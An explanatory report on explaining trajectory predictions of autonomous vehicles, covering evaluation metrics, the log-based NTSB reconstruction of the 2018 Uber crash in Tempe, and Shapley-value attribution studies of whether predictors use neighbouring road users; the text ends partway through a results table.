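# Explaining predictions of how AI-controlled vehicles, drones and robots will behave

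## What is predicted, and what counts as an explanation

Self-driving cars, delivery robots and autonomous drones use learned models to choose their movements. These models are programs, mostly neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training data. This report uses "AI-controlled object" for any vehicle, drone, robot or simulated agent that such a model controls. An AI-controlled object has to forecast how the people and vehicles around it will move, and those people have to forecast what it will do. Explainable AI is the field that tries to establish why an object made a particular forecast or movement. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) treats explanation as part of making self-driving vehicles safe, because driving errors can kill or injure people.

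In an imagined case, an automated car brakes hard on a clear, dry street, and nobody aboard can see why. The passenger wants to know whether to stay in the car. The test driver, who sits at the wheel to take over if necessary, wants to know whether the car will do the same at the next crossing. An engineer wants to find the component and the input that triggered the braking. If a van hit the car from behind, an investigator needs a cause consistent with the records.

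One answer is unlikely to serve all four. *Toward Explainability in Urban Motion Prediction* (Okanovic, Stolz and Hillbrand, 2025) cites an international standard, ISO 22989, under which a system is explainable if it can express the important factors behind a decision in a way people understand. It also cites a companion standard, ISO 24028, under which what counts as understandable depends on who is asking.

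### Two kinds of prediction

The car may have braked because its software predicted that a parked scooter would pull out. In trajectory prediction, also called motion forecasting, a model uses an object's recent motion and surroundings to estimate its positions over the next few seconds. The object whose motion is predicted, here the scooter, is called the target object. The test driver predicts what the car itself will do, using a mental model, which is a working idea of how the car makes decisions.

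Explaining the forecast for the scooter does not necessarily help the test driver. An engineer may know which inputs moved that forecast and still be unable to say where the car will brake next week. It is also possible to predict a car's failures without understanding its network. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes six imaginary driving systems that all have an average performance of 62.5 per cent but fail on different roads. One system's failures can be predicted well from a simple function of how winding the road is, so a passenger could avoid mountain roads. For two others, the failures follow a complicated pattern, if they follow any. The paper puts anticipating failures ahead of explaining them afterwards, which suits the passenger better than the investigator.

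People can also find behaviour easy to predict and still find it odd. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, separate three properties of an agent's plan:

- An explicable plan is close to what an observer expects, given a known goal.
- A predictable plan leaves the observer few possible continuations to choose between.
- A legible plan shows the observer which goal the agent is pursuing.

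In one of their examples, a robot with a projecting arm takes a detour because the arm might hit a wall on the direct route. An observer who does not know about the arm can soon predict how the detour will continue, but does not know why the robot is taking it. Similarly, regular passengers in a car that brakes at the same empty corner every morning learn to expect the jolt without knowing why the car brakes.

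### From sensors to brakes

Kuznietsov and colleagues divide a conventional system into perception, prediction and planning, and control. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) supply the data. Perception software turns the data into a list of objects and signs and works out where the car is. Prediction software forecasts how other road users will move. Planning software chooses the car's next path, and control software converts that path into steering, acceleration and braking.

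The unexplained braking could have started at any of these stages. Perception may have mistaken a plume of steam for a solid object. The predictor may have wrongly forecast that a pedestrian on the kerb would step into the road, or the planner may have kept too wide a margin around a sensible forecast. Kuznietsov and colleagues consider errors easier to trace in a modular system because an engineer can inspect what each stage passed to the next.

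End-to-end models merge the stages into one network, which takes in sensor data and outputs steering commands or, where control stays separate, a planned path. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing such systems, while the robotaxi company Waymo says that pure end-to-end systems do not meet its safety bar at the scale it operates. Waymo has an interest in saying so because, as Axios points out, the standards it recommends would reward its long head start. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* calls the usual contrast between the two companies exaggerated and cites EMMA, a Waymo research model that maps camera data directly to planned paths, among other outputs.

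Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the company's current design as falling between the modular and end-to-end approaches. The components exchange embeddings, which are long lists of numbers with no fixed human meaning, and engineers can train all the components together. The model also produces readable intermediate results, such as objects and road elements. A single component both forecasts the movements of other road users and generates paths for the car, so prediction and planning are no longer separate programs.

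A separate validation layer then checks every proposed path. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes this layer as also AI-based, with hard limits taken from physics and traffic law. If the layer had rejected a path just before the braking, the engineer could learn from a record of the rejection which limit the path broke, but not why the driving model proposed that path.

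### What a trajectory predictor takes in and gives out

In Waymo's *Motion Prediction* challenge, a widely used test, models receive a map and one second of past movement, and must predict the positions of up to eight objects over the next eight seconds. The data come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues built from more than 570 hours of driving in six American cities (*Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, 2021). The dataset gives each object's position, size, heading and velocity ten times a second. The map shows lanes, road edges, stop signs, crosswalks and the state of traffic signals.

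Some predictors skip this list and work directly from camera images or laser points. *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls these perception-based, and calls predictors that use the list scenario-based. The difference matters for explanation because one can ask how much the cyclist contributed to a scenario-based prediction, whereas an explanation of a prediction from raw images has to start with pixels.

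The simplest predictors need no explanation because anyone can see how they work. A constant-velocity model, for example, predicts that an object will keep its present speed and direction, but it doesn't account for the road or other road users. Learned predictors account for both, but Shi and colleagues list their lack of interpretability among the field's main problems.

A predictor normally returns several paths, because the same recent movement can lead to different futures. A car nearing a junction may go straight on, turn or stop, and an average of those paths might run over the kerb. According to *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (Knoche, de Geus and Leibe, 2026), predictors usually return six paths per object, each with a confidence score.

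Several predicted paths are awkward to score against the single future that happened. The most common measure, minADE (minimum average displacement error), averages each path's distance from the object's true position over all time steps, then takes the smallest average and ignores the other paths. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to what happened, so a lower score is better.

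Suppose that the car at the junction goes straight on, and that two predictors return the same three paths with different confidences:

| Predicted path | Error after 1, 2 and 3 seconds | Average error | Confidence, predictor A | Confidence, predictor B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 m | 1.0 m | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Right turn | 1, 5, 12 m | 6.0 m | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Stop | 3, 9, 18 m | 10.0 m | 0.05 | 0.80 |

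Both predictors have a minADE of 1.0 metre. If we treat each path as one possible outcome, predictor A's NLL is −ln 0.80, or about 0.22, and predictor B's is −ln 0.05, or about 3.00. Only NLL registers that predictor B expected the car to stop, which is what a planner following behind would most need to know. (In practice NLL uses a probability density over positions, so it also penalises a narrow forecast in the wrong place.)

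A model can also improve its minADE just by proposing more paths, since an extra path can lower the minimum but never raise it. Finet, Da Silva Martins and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction*, warn that large sets of paths can produce deceptively low errors, and that minADE reveals little about the quality of a model's uncertainty. They also point out that when each object is scored separately, the best path for one pedestrian and the best path for another may never occur together in any future the model proposed.

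Knoche and colleagues find that the popular benchmarks conflict, because a model scores better on distance-based measures when it bunches its paths around the most likely outcome, and better on coverage-based measures when it spreads them out. They therefore train on NLL and only afterwards pick the paths that suit each measure. The resulting model achieved the best results on all the metrics of Waymo's benchmark.

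The choice of score also affects explanations, because some methods explain a model's accuracy rather than its output. Suppose that deleting the data on the car's indicator lights turns predictor A into predictor B. The lights then matter a great deal under NLL but contribute nothing under minADE, because the three paths have not moved.

### Human drivers in the data, software on the road

Most public datasets record human road users, and Ettinger and colleagues say such data is meant to teach models to imitate human manoeuvres. In some datasets, though, software drove the vehicle carrying the sensors part of the time. *PAVE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared well-known datasets and found that the older KITTI dataset contains only human driving, while nuScenes and Waymo's datasets mix human and automated driving without labelling which is which.

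Researchers have some data on automated driving. *A Unified Longitudinal Trajectory Dataset for Automated Vehicle* (2024) draws on 13 open datasets, and Li and colleagues have released 140 hours of labelled driving from five production models. Their "autonomous" label does not necessarily mean "driverless", because it covers driver-assistance systems that a person may still have to supervise.

When the target object is AI-controlled, a software update can change how it behaves. Waymo describes a continuous cycle in which it flags poor driving, generates better alternatives, trains on them, tests the result in simulation and deploys the improved driving software. Human drivers differ from one another and their habits probably change slowly, whereas cars that share a software version may behave much alike and then all change within days. If they do, a predictor trained on last year's recordings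 would forecast a driving style those cars no longer use.

There is some evidence of such a gap. Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, point out that the dataset has contained the same 103,354 scenes since 2021 and so mostly reflects driving software from before that year. They compared it with helicopter footage of robotaxis in and around Phoenix from January 2023. In all three situations they examined (moving off at traffic lights, following another car and changing lanes), the robotaxis' behaviour fell outside the range in the dataset, which had too few short gaps between vehicles and abrupt decelerations.

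It is unclear how much of this comes from software updates. The paper acknowledges that the experiment was not fully controlled, because the cities differed and Waymo had smoothed its recorded tracks with a process that can flatten sudden braking. The comparison is still a good reason to check old data before relying on it. Explanations need the same check, because one that an engineer worked out for one software version may not hold for the next.

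### Kinds of explanation

Post-hoc methods explain a finished model that was not designed to be readable. They usually have access only to the model's inputs and outputs. Most of the explanations in this report are post-hoc.

Feature attribution gives each input a score for how much it contributed to an output or to the output's accuracy. For the braking car, the scooter might get a high score and the parked van behind it a low one. Shapley values are a common type of score, calculated by averaging an input's added effect over all combinations of the other inputs.

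A surrogate model is a simple model that imitates a complicated one, either for all inputs or only for those near a single case. An engineer might approximate a car's braking network with a short list of if-then rules and read those instead. Fidelity measures how closely the surrogate's outputs match the original's, but high fidelity can mislead. If a car brakes hard in one moment out of a hundred, a surrogate that never brakes hard matches the network 99 per cent of the time but can't explain the hard braking, which is the event people want explained.

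Some models, such as small decision trees, are readable by design. A reasonably experienced user can follow their steps from input to output, so they don't need a second model to interpret them. Kuznietsov and colleagues see two drawbacks. Designers need extensive knowledge of driving to build such models, and readers need expertise that passengers, for example, do not have. A system can also be too large to trace even when every part of it is readable.

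The engineer and the investigator care most about whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes what actually produced the output. One way to check is a counterfactual test, in which an engineer changes one thing in the scene, runs the model again and sees whether the behaviour changes as the explanation implies. If the explanation is that the car braked for the scooter, the car should drive on when the engineer deletes the scooter from the recording.

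### Why a plausible explanation can be wrong

Explanations often come from a different process than the decision. Kuznietsov and colleagues define an explainable system as one that gives an explanation along with its output, and they caution that the explanation may not reflect the causal chain behind the decision. A language model that has learned from many human accounts of driving can explain almost any sudden stop in a city with "a pedestrian was near the kerb", which sounds right because a careful human driver would have braked for that reason. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* makes the general point that such models can mimic human-like explanations without giving the actual ones.

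Attributions and surrogates can mislead even when they involve no language. Pedestrians tend to appear near crossings, so a model that responds to the painted stripes may seem to respond to people. A surrogate can match the original model's outputs while relying on different inputs. Kuznietsov and colleagues warn against treating importance as causation, because one can often change the supposedly important inputs and get the same prediction.

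They also distinguish justification from explanation. Someone can argue convincingly that braking was the right decision without knowing how the software produced that decision. An investigator who mistakes the argument for an account of the cause could miss a fault that happened to do no harm this time.

Follow-up questions are one way to probe a model's stated reason. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment on four driving scenes with Video-LLaMA2, a model that answers questions about video. The researchers asked it to explain the scene or the driving decision, then asked causal, contrastive and counterfactual questions. Contradictory answers would cast doubt on an explanation, but consistent answers are weaker evidence that it is right, because a model can be consistently wrong about itself. Testing a model's claim about what would happen without a pedestrian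 requires removing the pedestrian from the scene and observing whether the driving changes.

Even that test can mislead. If the pedestrian stood at the kerb while the traffic light was red, the car will stop with or without the pedestrian, so deleting only the pedestrian would wrongly suggest that the model ignores people. The engineer also has to test changing the light alone, and then making both changes together. An edited scene may also be unlike anything in the training data, in which case the car's reaction may be due more to the editing than to the missing pedestrian.

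## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe: an explanation recovered from logs

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own sensors and computers. An operator employed by Uber sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The road was dry and had street lighting, but it had no crosswalk where Herzberg crossed.

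The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, spent 20 months on the case. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, so investigators had to explain why the car didn't brake for her. Much of the explanation in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) comes from data that the software recorded while driving.

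### How Uber's software predicted paths

Ryan et al. (2024) note in *What's my role?* that the system used machine-learned components to detect objects, classify them and predict their paths. The NTSB could still describe the main steps in words. The software classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. It then predicted the object's path from its goal and its tracking history. The goal depended on the class. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane would normally have the goal of continuing along that lane. The tracking history listed the places where the sensors had already detected the object.

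Two rules in this design turned out to matter:

- An object classed as "other" had no goal. The software treated it as stationary, and did not count it as a possible obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path.
- When an object's class changed, the software stopped using its tracking history and made a new prediction as if the object had just appeared.

The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, because its design did not account for jaywalking. It could still use such a pedestrian's observed velocity to predict that they would cross, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

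### The last 5.6 seconds

Herzberg was walking from the car's left to its right, towards the lane in which the car was travelling at about 44 mph. This table condenses the NTSB's timeline:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | In the car's path? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | No |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | No |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | No |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | No |
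| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | No |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | No |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | No |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary | Partly |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane | Fully |

Until the last second or so, whenever the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it predicted that she would stay where she was. When the classification stayed the same, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane, parallel to the car. It never predicted that she would walk across the road. Even 1.2 seconds before impact, it predicted that a bicycle would travel along the car's lane, and it detected the danger only because she was already in that lane.

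The software's forecast 1.5 seconds before impact, that Herzberg would stay still, also led to a bad plan. She was by then partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to steer around her to the right. That might have worked for a stationary object, but she was walking to the right, and within 0.3 seconds the manoeuvre was no longer possible.

The records also show that the car slowed from 44.6 to 43.2 mph between 2.6 and 1.2 seconds before impact because the software was preparing for a right turn at the next junction. Without the records, this slowdown could be mistaken for a weak reaction to Herzberg.

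### Why losing the history makes a walker look stationary

Velocity is a change in position divided by the time it took, so software needs at least two positions to calculate it. Suppose that a person walks towards a car's lane at 1.4 metres per second, and that the software records a position every half second while changing its mind about the class:

| Time | Distance from the lane | Class | Speed, using all positions | Speed, using positions since the last class change |
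|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 6.3 m | Vehicle | Unknown | Unknown |
| 0.5 s | 5.6 m | Vehicle | 1.4 m/s | 1.4 m/s |
| 1.0 s | 4.9 m | Bicycle | 1.4 m/s | Unknown |
| 1.5 s | 4.2 m | Vehicle | 1.4 m/s | Unknown |
| 2.0 s | 3.5 m | Bicycle | 1.4 m/s | Unknown |

At 2.0 seconds, software that keeps all the positions can calculate that the person will reach the lane in 3.5 ÷ 1.4 = 2.5 seconds. If the software discards the earlier positions, it has only the current one and can't calculate a speed. If it then assumes a speed of zero, it predicts that the person will still be 3.5 metres from the lane 2.5 seconds later. Each change of class repeats this mistake with the person slightly closer to the lane.

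A very short tracking history improves a prediction little. 2.5 seconds before impact, the software predicted that Herzberg would follow the left lane, having classed her as a bicycle for only a tenth of a second. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 14 centimetres in that time, which measurement error can easily hide. The prediction therefore probably relied more on the assumption that bicycles follow lanes than on her actual movement. In tests of a driver-assistance camera, *Early warning of pedestrians and cyclists* (2021) found that even 30 position readings were usually too few to estimate a pedestrian's walking direction accurately. The camera also lost pedestrians for a few milliseconds and then gave them new identities, so one person could look like several.

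Trackers still lose people in this way, though usually because the detector misses them for a moment, not because it changes their class. *Beyond Leaderboard Scores* (2026) tested what happens when a detector briefly loses a pedestrian. After gaps of half a second, three of the trackers recovered the pedestrian's earlier identity in 60 to 79 per cent of cases. Some trackers discard the identity once they stop estimating where the missing person is, while others keep it in case the person reappears.

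Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking* that most predictors train on clean histories and so never learn to handle such faults. They give the predictor an estimate of how uncertain each past position is, which rises when several detections could belong to the person being tracked. This improved forecasts made from real tracker output, but the method does not deal with missing positions or with recovery after a tracker has switched identities. The identity switch is the closest equivalent to what happened in Tempe.

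### Late recognition and suppressed braking

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or deceleration that increased faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software did not brake for the first second, a delay Uber called action suppression. During that second the software could check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over, but the operator got no alert when the delay began. Uber had introduced the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

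After the delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could prevent the collision. Braking could no longer prevent it, so 0.2 seconds before impact the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The late recognition probably did more harm than the delay. A rough calculation from Uber's limits suggests that if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph, because the braking force could build up only slowly. It could have stopped in time if it had started braking 2.5 seconds before impact, but at that point the software was predicting that she would ride along the next lane.

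Volvo's own emergency braking might also have prevented the crash, but Uber switched it off whenever its software was driving. One reason was that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, and its system avoided the collision in 17 of them. In the other three it cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so these results may be optimistic.

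### The operator and the probable cause

Uber relied on the operator to handle emergencies that the software could not. Video from inside the car shows that she looked down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. Her streaming account was playing a television show throughout the trip.

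Her lawyers disputed part of this. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), they said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on another phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had earlier decided not to charge Uber.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. It found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her. It also named several contributing factors:

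- Uber had inadequate procedures for assessing risk, supervised its operators poorly and did too little about automation complacency, which is people's tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails.
- Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.
- Arizona's transport department did not oversee the testing of automated vehicles sufficiently.

The NTSB's findings treat the failed prediction as a limitation that Uber should have expected and guarded against, but the statement of probable cause does not mention it. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. The failed prediction explains why the software did not slow the car for Herzberg, but not why Uber had so few other safeguards. About five months before the crash, for example, Uber had stopped putting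 a second employee in each test car.

### What made the explanation possible

Investigators could trace the failure because Uber's software recorded its intermediate steps in terms that people can read. For each moment, they had the software's classification of Herzberg, the path it predicted for her and its plan for the car. They also knew how the software used goals and tracking history to get from one step to the next. They could therefore see that the sensors had detected her, that the software had classified her wrongly and inconsistently, and that the planner had acted on a bad prediction.

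The investigators depended on Uber for most of this evidence. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, states that Uber provided a summary of the data and a playback of the sensor recordings. Investigators used the playback to build the timeline. Volvo's recorders confirmed the car's movements but held no information about object classes or predicted paths.

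The records show that the software classed Herzberg as a bicycle, but not what in the lidar data led it to do so. It is also unclear why the software never classed her as a pedestrian. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that the software could recognise pedestrians only near crosswalks, and one passage in the NTSB's final report seems to support this. But another passage says that the software could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks but did not predict that they would cross.

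The two rules also do not account for every forecast. At both 2.6 and 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had just reclassified Herzberg as a bicycle, but it predicted that she would stay still the first time and move along the lane the second. The NTSB cautions that path prediction relied on many factors beyond those in its timeline.

As a kind of counterfactual test, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through software from September 2018. This version classed Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and predicted that she would cross. It would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact and prevented the crash. But unlike the original software, it kept an object's history when its class changed, allowed for jaywalking and did not suppress braking, and Uber had made other changes too. It also classified Herzberg correctly early on, so the test shows little about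 how much the lost history mattered. To find that out, Uber would have had to rerun the original software, changed only to keep an object's history.

The same approach has worked for another crash. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses published investigation reports to reconstruct how a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, just after a human driver had hit her. Nearly two seconds before the first collision, the robotaxi's predicted paths for the other car and the pedestrian already indicated that the two might collide, but the software did not account for that possibility. It later lost track of the pedestrian, detecting her only intermittently in the last two seconds before hitting her. After stopping, it misclassified the crash as a side impact and pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Because the predicted paths were recorded, investigators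 could tell that the software had the information needed to predict the first collision but did not use it.

### What would be missing with a single network

If one network had turned the sensor data directly into a path for the car, as end-to-end driving models do, investigators would still have had the sensor recordings, the car's speed and planned path, and the video of the operator. They would have known that the sensors had picked up Herzberg and that the planned path did not avoid her. If separate software had controlled emergency braking, they could also have found the one-second delay.

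Without logs of the software's intermediate steps, investigators would not have known how the pedestrian's classification changed, what goals the software assigned to her, or that it predicted she would stay still or follow a lane. They also could not have seen when it discarded her tracking history. A single network could have a similar weakness, for example if it gave too little weight to earlier sensor readings, but no log entry would show it. Investigators would have to guess at the cause and check each guess with counterfactual tests.

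If the network also produced readable intermediate results, as Waymo's does, investigators would have to check whether the planned path depended on them. With Uber's software, they already knew it did, because the planner was designed to change the car's path when it crossed another object's predicted path.

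## Shapley values applied to trajectory predictors

A neural trajectory predictor produces no readable record like Uber's logs, so an engineer who wants to know which inputs a forecast depends on has to remove an input, rerun the model and measure the change. That change depends on which other inputs remain. For example, a neighbour's movements may improve the forecast a lot when the model has no information about the target object's past, but hardly at all when it has that information.

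The Shapley value of an input is its contribution averaged over the possible combinations of the other inputs. Lloyd Shapley introduced the method in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. For a trajectory predictor, the players are inputs such as the target's history and each neighbouring road user. The proceeds are the quantity the engineer wants to explain, such as the accuracy of the forecast.

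### The formula, worked for two cues

Suppose that a predictor forecasts a pedestrian's path from two cues. The pedestrian's own history alone cuts the error by 2.5 metres, a neighbour's movements alone cut it by 0.4 metres, and both together cut it by 3.1 metres. An engineer can add the cues in either order, and credit each one with the improvement that follows when it is added:

| Order | Credit to history | Credit to neighbour |
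|---|---|---|
| History first, then neighbour | 2.5 m | 3.1 − 2.5 = 0.6 m |
| Neighbour first, then history | 3.1 − 0.4 = 2.7 m | 0.4 m |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 2.6 m | 0.5 m |

The two values add up to the full 3.1 metres. Using both cues together gives an improvement 0.2 metres larger than the sum of their separate effects, and each value includes half of that difference.

For any number of inputs, let N be the set of all n inputs and let v(S) be the result when the model has only the inputs in the set S. The Shapley value of input i is

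φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The second bracket is the effect of adding i to the inputs in S. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those inputs come before i. With two inputs, both shares are one half, which gives the averages in the table.

Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation*, list four properties that together single out this formula:

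- The values add up to the total.
- Two inputs that have the same effect in every combination get the same value.
- An input that never changes the result gets zero.
- The values for a sum of two results are the sums of the separate values.

An input's Shapley value can differ from the change caused by deleting that input. Suppose two neighbours walk side by side and provide the model with the same information. Including either one cuts the error by 0.4 metres, and including both cuts it by the same amount. Each neighbour then has a Shapley value of 0.2 metres, although deleting only one would not change the error.

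### Why exact values are expensive

Each input is either present or absent, so n inputs have 2ⁿ combinations, and calculating Shapley values exactly generally requires a model run for each one. For a single forecast, two inputs take 4 runs, ten take 1,024, and 24 take almost 17 million. Exact calculation is NP-hard in general, which means no one knows an efficient method that works in every case.

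Engineers usually estimate Shapley values rather than compute them exactly. They put the inputs in a random order, run the model with none of them, and run it again after adding each one. A pass through 24 inputs takes 25 runs and yields one estimate for every input, so averaging over 1,000 random orders takes 25,000 runs. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many. Mitchell and colleagues got more accurate estimates from the same number of runs by spreading their sample more evenly over the possible orders. Sampling error matters most for inputs with little effect, because it can make a slightly helpful input appear harmful.

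### What to explain, and what replaces a missing input

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes a family of explanation methods by how they remove inputs, which behaviour of the model they analyse, and how they summarise the effects. Using Shapley values determines only how the effects are summarised, so two engineers can get different Shapley values for the same forecast if they remove inputs differently or analyse different model behaviour.

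Shapley values can measure how much each input contributes to the predicted path, the model's uncertainty or its accuracy. Suppose the forecast is 1 metre to the right of the true path without a neighbouring agent in the input, and 1 metre to the left with it. The neighbour moves the forecast by 2 metres but leaves the size of the error unchanged, so it contributes a lot to the predicted path and nothing to accuracy. An engineer who wants to know why a car braked for a cyclist needs the contribution to the predicted path, because the car acted on that path whether or not it was right. Attributing accuracy also requires knowing where the cyclist went, so it only works after the event.

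Replacing a removed input is a problem because most networks need a value for every input. One option is a fixed baseline, such as zero or the average. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows that an all-zero baseline can give counterintuitive results, because the meaning of zero can be arbitrary. In a traffic scene, zero is a real position. If the coordinates are centred on the target, setting a neighbour's position to zero puts the neighbour on top of the target.

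*Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists three other common replacements: a random one, a conditional one and one that follows the causal structure of the data. A random replacement can produce impossible scenes, such as a cyclist inside a parked van. A conditional replacement comes from examples that match the inputs still present. This keeps the scene realistic but spreads credit among inputs that tend to occur together.

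This spreading can give credit to an input that the model ignores. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) trained a simple model to predict diabetes progression. The model used only three of its ten inputs, but the conditional method also gave credit to the other seven, while a fixed baseline gave them zero. Similarly, a conditional method could give credit to the stripes of a crossing when the model responds only to pedestrians.

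Supporters of Shapley values often cite the proof that only one formula has the desired properties. Sundararajan and Najmi object that this uniqueness means little because the variants give such different results. The proof applies only once v(S) has been chosen, and it doesn't show how to choose it.

### A version for trajectory predictors

Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2022) used Shapley values in *You Mostly Walk Alone* to find out whether trajectory predictors use information about neighbours. The developers of several leading models had partly credited their good results to the use of interactions between road users. Makansi and colleagues attributed accuracy because they wanted to know which information helps a model perform well. They measured accuracy with NLL where the model gave probabilities and with minADE where it did not.

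They replaced the target's history with a static one, as if the target had been standing still. In these predictors, one component turns each object's history into a list of numbers, a second does the same for the target's relationship with its neighbours, and a third turns both into predicted paths. The second component treats the scene as a graph, in which links join the target to its neighbours. Cutting a link removes that neighbour from the calculation, as if it had never been in the scene, so they needed no replacement history for neighbours.

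Replacing the history with a static one makes the comparison between history and neighbours uneven. If a pedestrian has been standing at the kerb, the replacement is identical to the true history, which then gets a value of zero even if the forecast depends on it completely. If the pedestrian has been walking, the replacement gives the model false information instead of none, which probably inflates the value of the history. Neither effect explains why the neighbours' values are close to zero.

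Neighbours differ from scene to scene, so Makansi and colleagues could not simply average the value of "neighbour 3" over a dataset. Instead they defined a social interaction score:

social interaction score = average over all cases of [ the highest φ(j) among the neighbours j ]

Here a positive φ(j) means that neighbour j improved the forecast. The score is the highest φ(j) rather than the mean, because usually only a few neighbours influence the target. If one of ten neighbours improves a forecast by 0.5 metres and the other nine have no effect, the mean is 0.05 metres but the highest value is 0.5 metres. The score ignores neighbours that make a forecast worse.

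Makansi and colleagues also added a random neighbour to each scene, taken from another scene or another time. The target never met this neighbour, so it should contribute almost nothing to a good model's prediction. If real neighbours score no higher than the random one, the model is not getting useful information from them. Makansi and colleagues acknowledge that a random pedestrian placed close to the target could still matter, because the target would have to avoid a collision, so they suggest keeping random neighbours at a distance.

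### Neighbours mattered in basketball but hardly at all in traffic

Makansi and colleagues tested three leading models from 2020, called Trajectron++, PECNet and Social-STGCNN. They also built a variant, Trajectron++Edge, which has a stronger history component and links the target to each neighbour separately. The original Trajectron++ merges all neighbours of the same type, such as pedestrians, before linking them to the target.

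Three of the datasets were common benchmarks. ETH-UCY contains 1,536 pedestrians in five scenes. The Stanford Drone Dataset (SDD) covers more than 11,000 pedestrians, cyclists, skaters and vehicles on a university campus. nuScenes has more than 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. The fourth dataset, SportVU, tracks the players and the ball in professional basketball games, where the researchers expected interactions to matter more.

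On all three common benchmarks, the target's history contributed most. The social interaction score was close to zero, and a random neighbour contributed almost exactly as much as the real ones. The researchers also removed all neighbours at once and measured the errors again. In this table, lower is better for both measures:

| Dataset | Model | minADE with neighbours | minADE without | NLL with neighbours | NLL without |
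|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH-UCY | Social-STGCNN | 0.45 | 0.45 | −1.05 | −0.95 |
| ETH-UCY | Trajectron++ | 0.30 | 0.31 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| ETH-UCY | Trajectron++Edge | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.39 | −0.41 |
| SDD | PECNet | 9.29 | 9.28 | – | – |
| SDD | Trajectron++ | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.76 | 1.75 |
| SDD | Trajectron++Edge | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| nuScenes | Trajectron++ | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
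| nuScenes | Trajectron++Edge | 0.26 | 0.26 | −1.28 | −1.26 |

(PECNet's errors on SDD are in pixels and those of the Trajectron++ models are in metres, so they are not comparable.)

The largest change is in Social-STGCNN's NLL, which was 0.10 worse without neighbours. This means the model typically assigned about a tenth more probability density to the true path with neighbours included. Its minADE did not change, so the neighbours would seem to contribute nothing on that measure alone. In three other rows, NLL was slightly better without neighbours.

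The basketball results were very different. This table also includes minFDE, the distance between the true final position and the closest predicted one:

| Model | minADE with / without neighbours | minFDE with / without | NLL with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| PECNet | 7.95 / 9.78 | 17.38 / 17.38 | – |
| Trajectron++ | 4.86 / 6.62 | 5.31 / 8.98 | 5.99 / 6.77 |
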